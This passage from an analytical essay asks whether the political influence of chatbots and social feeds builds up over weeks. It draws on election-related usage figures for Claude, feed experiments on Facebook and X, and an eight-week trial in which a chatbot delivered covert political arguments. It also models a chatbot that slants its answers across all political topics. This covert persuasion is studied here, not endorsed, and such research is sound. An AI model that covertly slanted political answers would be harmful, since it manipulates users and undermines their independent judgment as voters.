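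This seems to overstate how much effects accumulate. The effect of advertisements on ratings of candidates was nearly the same in battleground states as in other states. The estimated effect on voting intentions was 1.7 percentage points smaller in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0. That difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if advertisements worked less well on people who had already seen many. In the eight-week trial, people with more predicted chances to receive the covert arguments were no more persuaded than people with fewer.

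### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot's weekly effect also depends on how often political subjects come up. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September 2026. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

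Suppose Ana has ten conversations a week and her habits match these averages. She would talk about elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. If 80% of a conversation's effect survives each week, only about 1% would remain by the next conversation on the topic. The effects would barely accumulate, however persuasive each conversation was.

The result changes if the chatbot slants its answers on all political topics. At the September rate of 5.75%, Ana would have a conversation on politics, public policy or social issues roughly every 12 days. About 68% of the earlier effect would remain by the next conversation, so the total would level off at about three times the effect of one conversation. The strongest case for cumulative influence therefore involves a broad slant, which the eight-week trial didn't test.

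These shares depend heavily on definitions. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May 2026, found that politics was the main topic of only about half a percent of American conversations. Anthropic's broader figure included any conversation that touched on politics, policy or social issues. Only 3% of the political conversations in the outside analysis ended in advice or a recommendation.

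Political use also rises sharply around elections. The same analysis found that holding a primary in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. An effect on Election Day needs to last only until the person votes, so fading hardly matters. But Kalla and Broockman would also expect voters in a general election to be hardest to persuade at that point.

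Low-profile contests may be an exception. Most people asked Claude for information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help with a decision. Given Kalla and Broockman's results for ballot measures, influence could be greater in these contests than in a presidential race under either reading.

The usage figures are limited evidence about influence. They count conversations, not people, so 0.51% could mean that many users ask about elections occasionally or that a few ask constantly. If most of the questions come from people who follow politics closely, their opinions will probably be hard to change. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's. The figures also don't apply directly to feeds, which can show political posts to people who never ask for them.

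### Where the two readings predict different results

If influence accumulates, its effect should grow with weeks of exposure. In the eight-week trial, a weekly effect of 0.03 SD with an *r* of 0.8 would have reached 0.12 SD, well above the top of the trial's 95% interval (0.07 SD). The weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. These results favour the minimal-effects reading for occasional covert remarks, but a weekly effect of 0.008 SD would have been too small for the surveys to detect.

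The evidence on attachment to chatbots fits accumulation better. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, a month of conversations with a warm chatbot increased interest in AI companionship, but a single conversation had no detectable effect, though the comparison between the two wasn't randomised. Allcott and colleagues' results on screen time also support accumulation, since their model of habit works much like the formula for opinions.

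The two readings also differ on what should happen when exposure stops. Switching feeds off should change little if they have little influence, but opinions should start to drift back if feeds have built up a large effect that fades.

In the 2020 Facebook experiment, leaving Facebook for six weeks instead of one changed issue polarisation by no more than about 0.04 SD. If the influence stopped when people left and *r* is 0.8, the extra time away should have removed about two-thirds of any accumulated effect, so that effect could not have been much larger than 0.06 SD. This would favour minimal effects, but people continued to get political news and argument elsewhere, so the influence may not have stopped.

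Simple versions of the two readings can't fully explain the results from X. The minimal-effects reading fits the lack of change when people switched the ranked feed off, but not the shift of 0.12 SD when others switched it on. The cumulative formula can explain the shift, but with an *r* of 0.8, it should have shrunk to about 0.025 SD after seven weeks without the feed, and no such decline appeared. Either this effect fades much more slowly than that of a chatbot conversation, or the accounts people had followed continued to renew it. In the second case, the system's influence could last for years without growing from week to week.

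A better test would randomly assign people to 4, 16 or 52 weeks with the same slanted feed or chatbot, all ending on the same date. If only recent exposure matters, the three groups should end up with about the same opinions. If a fifth of the effect fades each week (*r* = 0.8), the total effects would be about 3, 4.9 and 5 times the weekly effect, so the two longer periods would be almost impossible to tell apart. If only 1% fades each week (*r* = 0.99), the totals would be about 4, 15 and 41 times the weekly effect. A four-month experiment could measure most of the influence in the first case, but would miss well over half of the first year's effect in the second.
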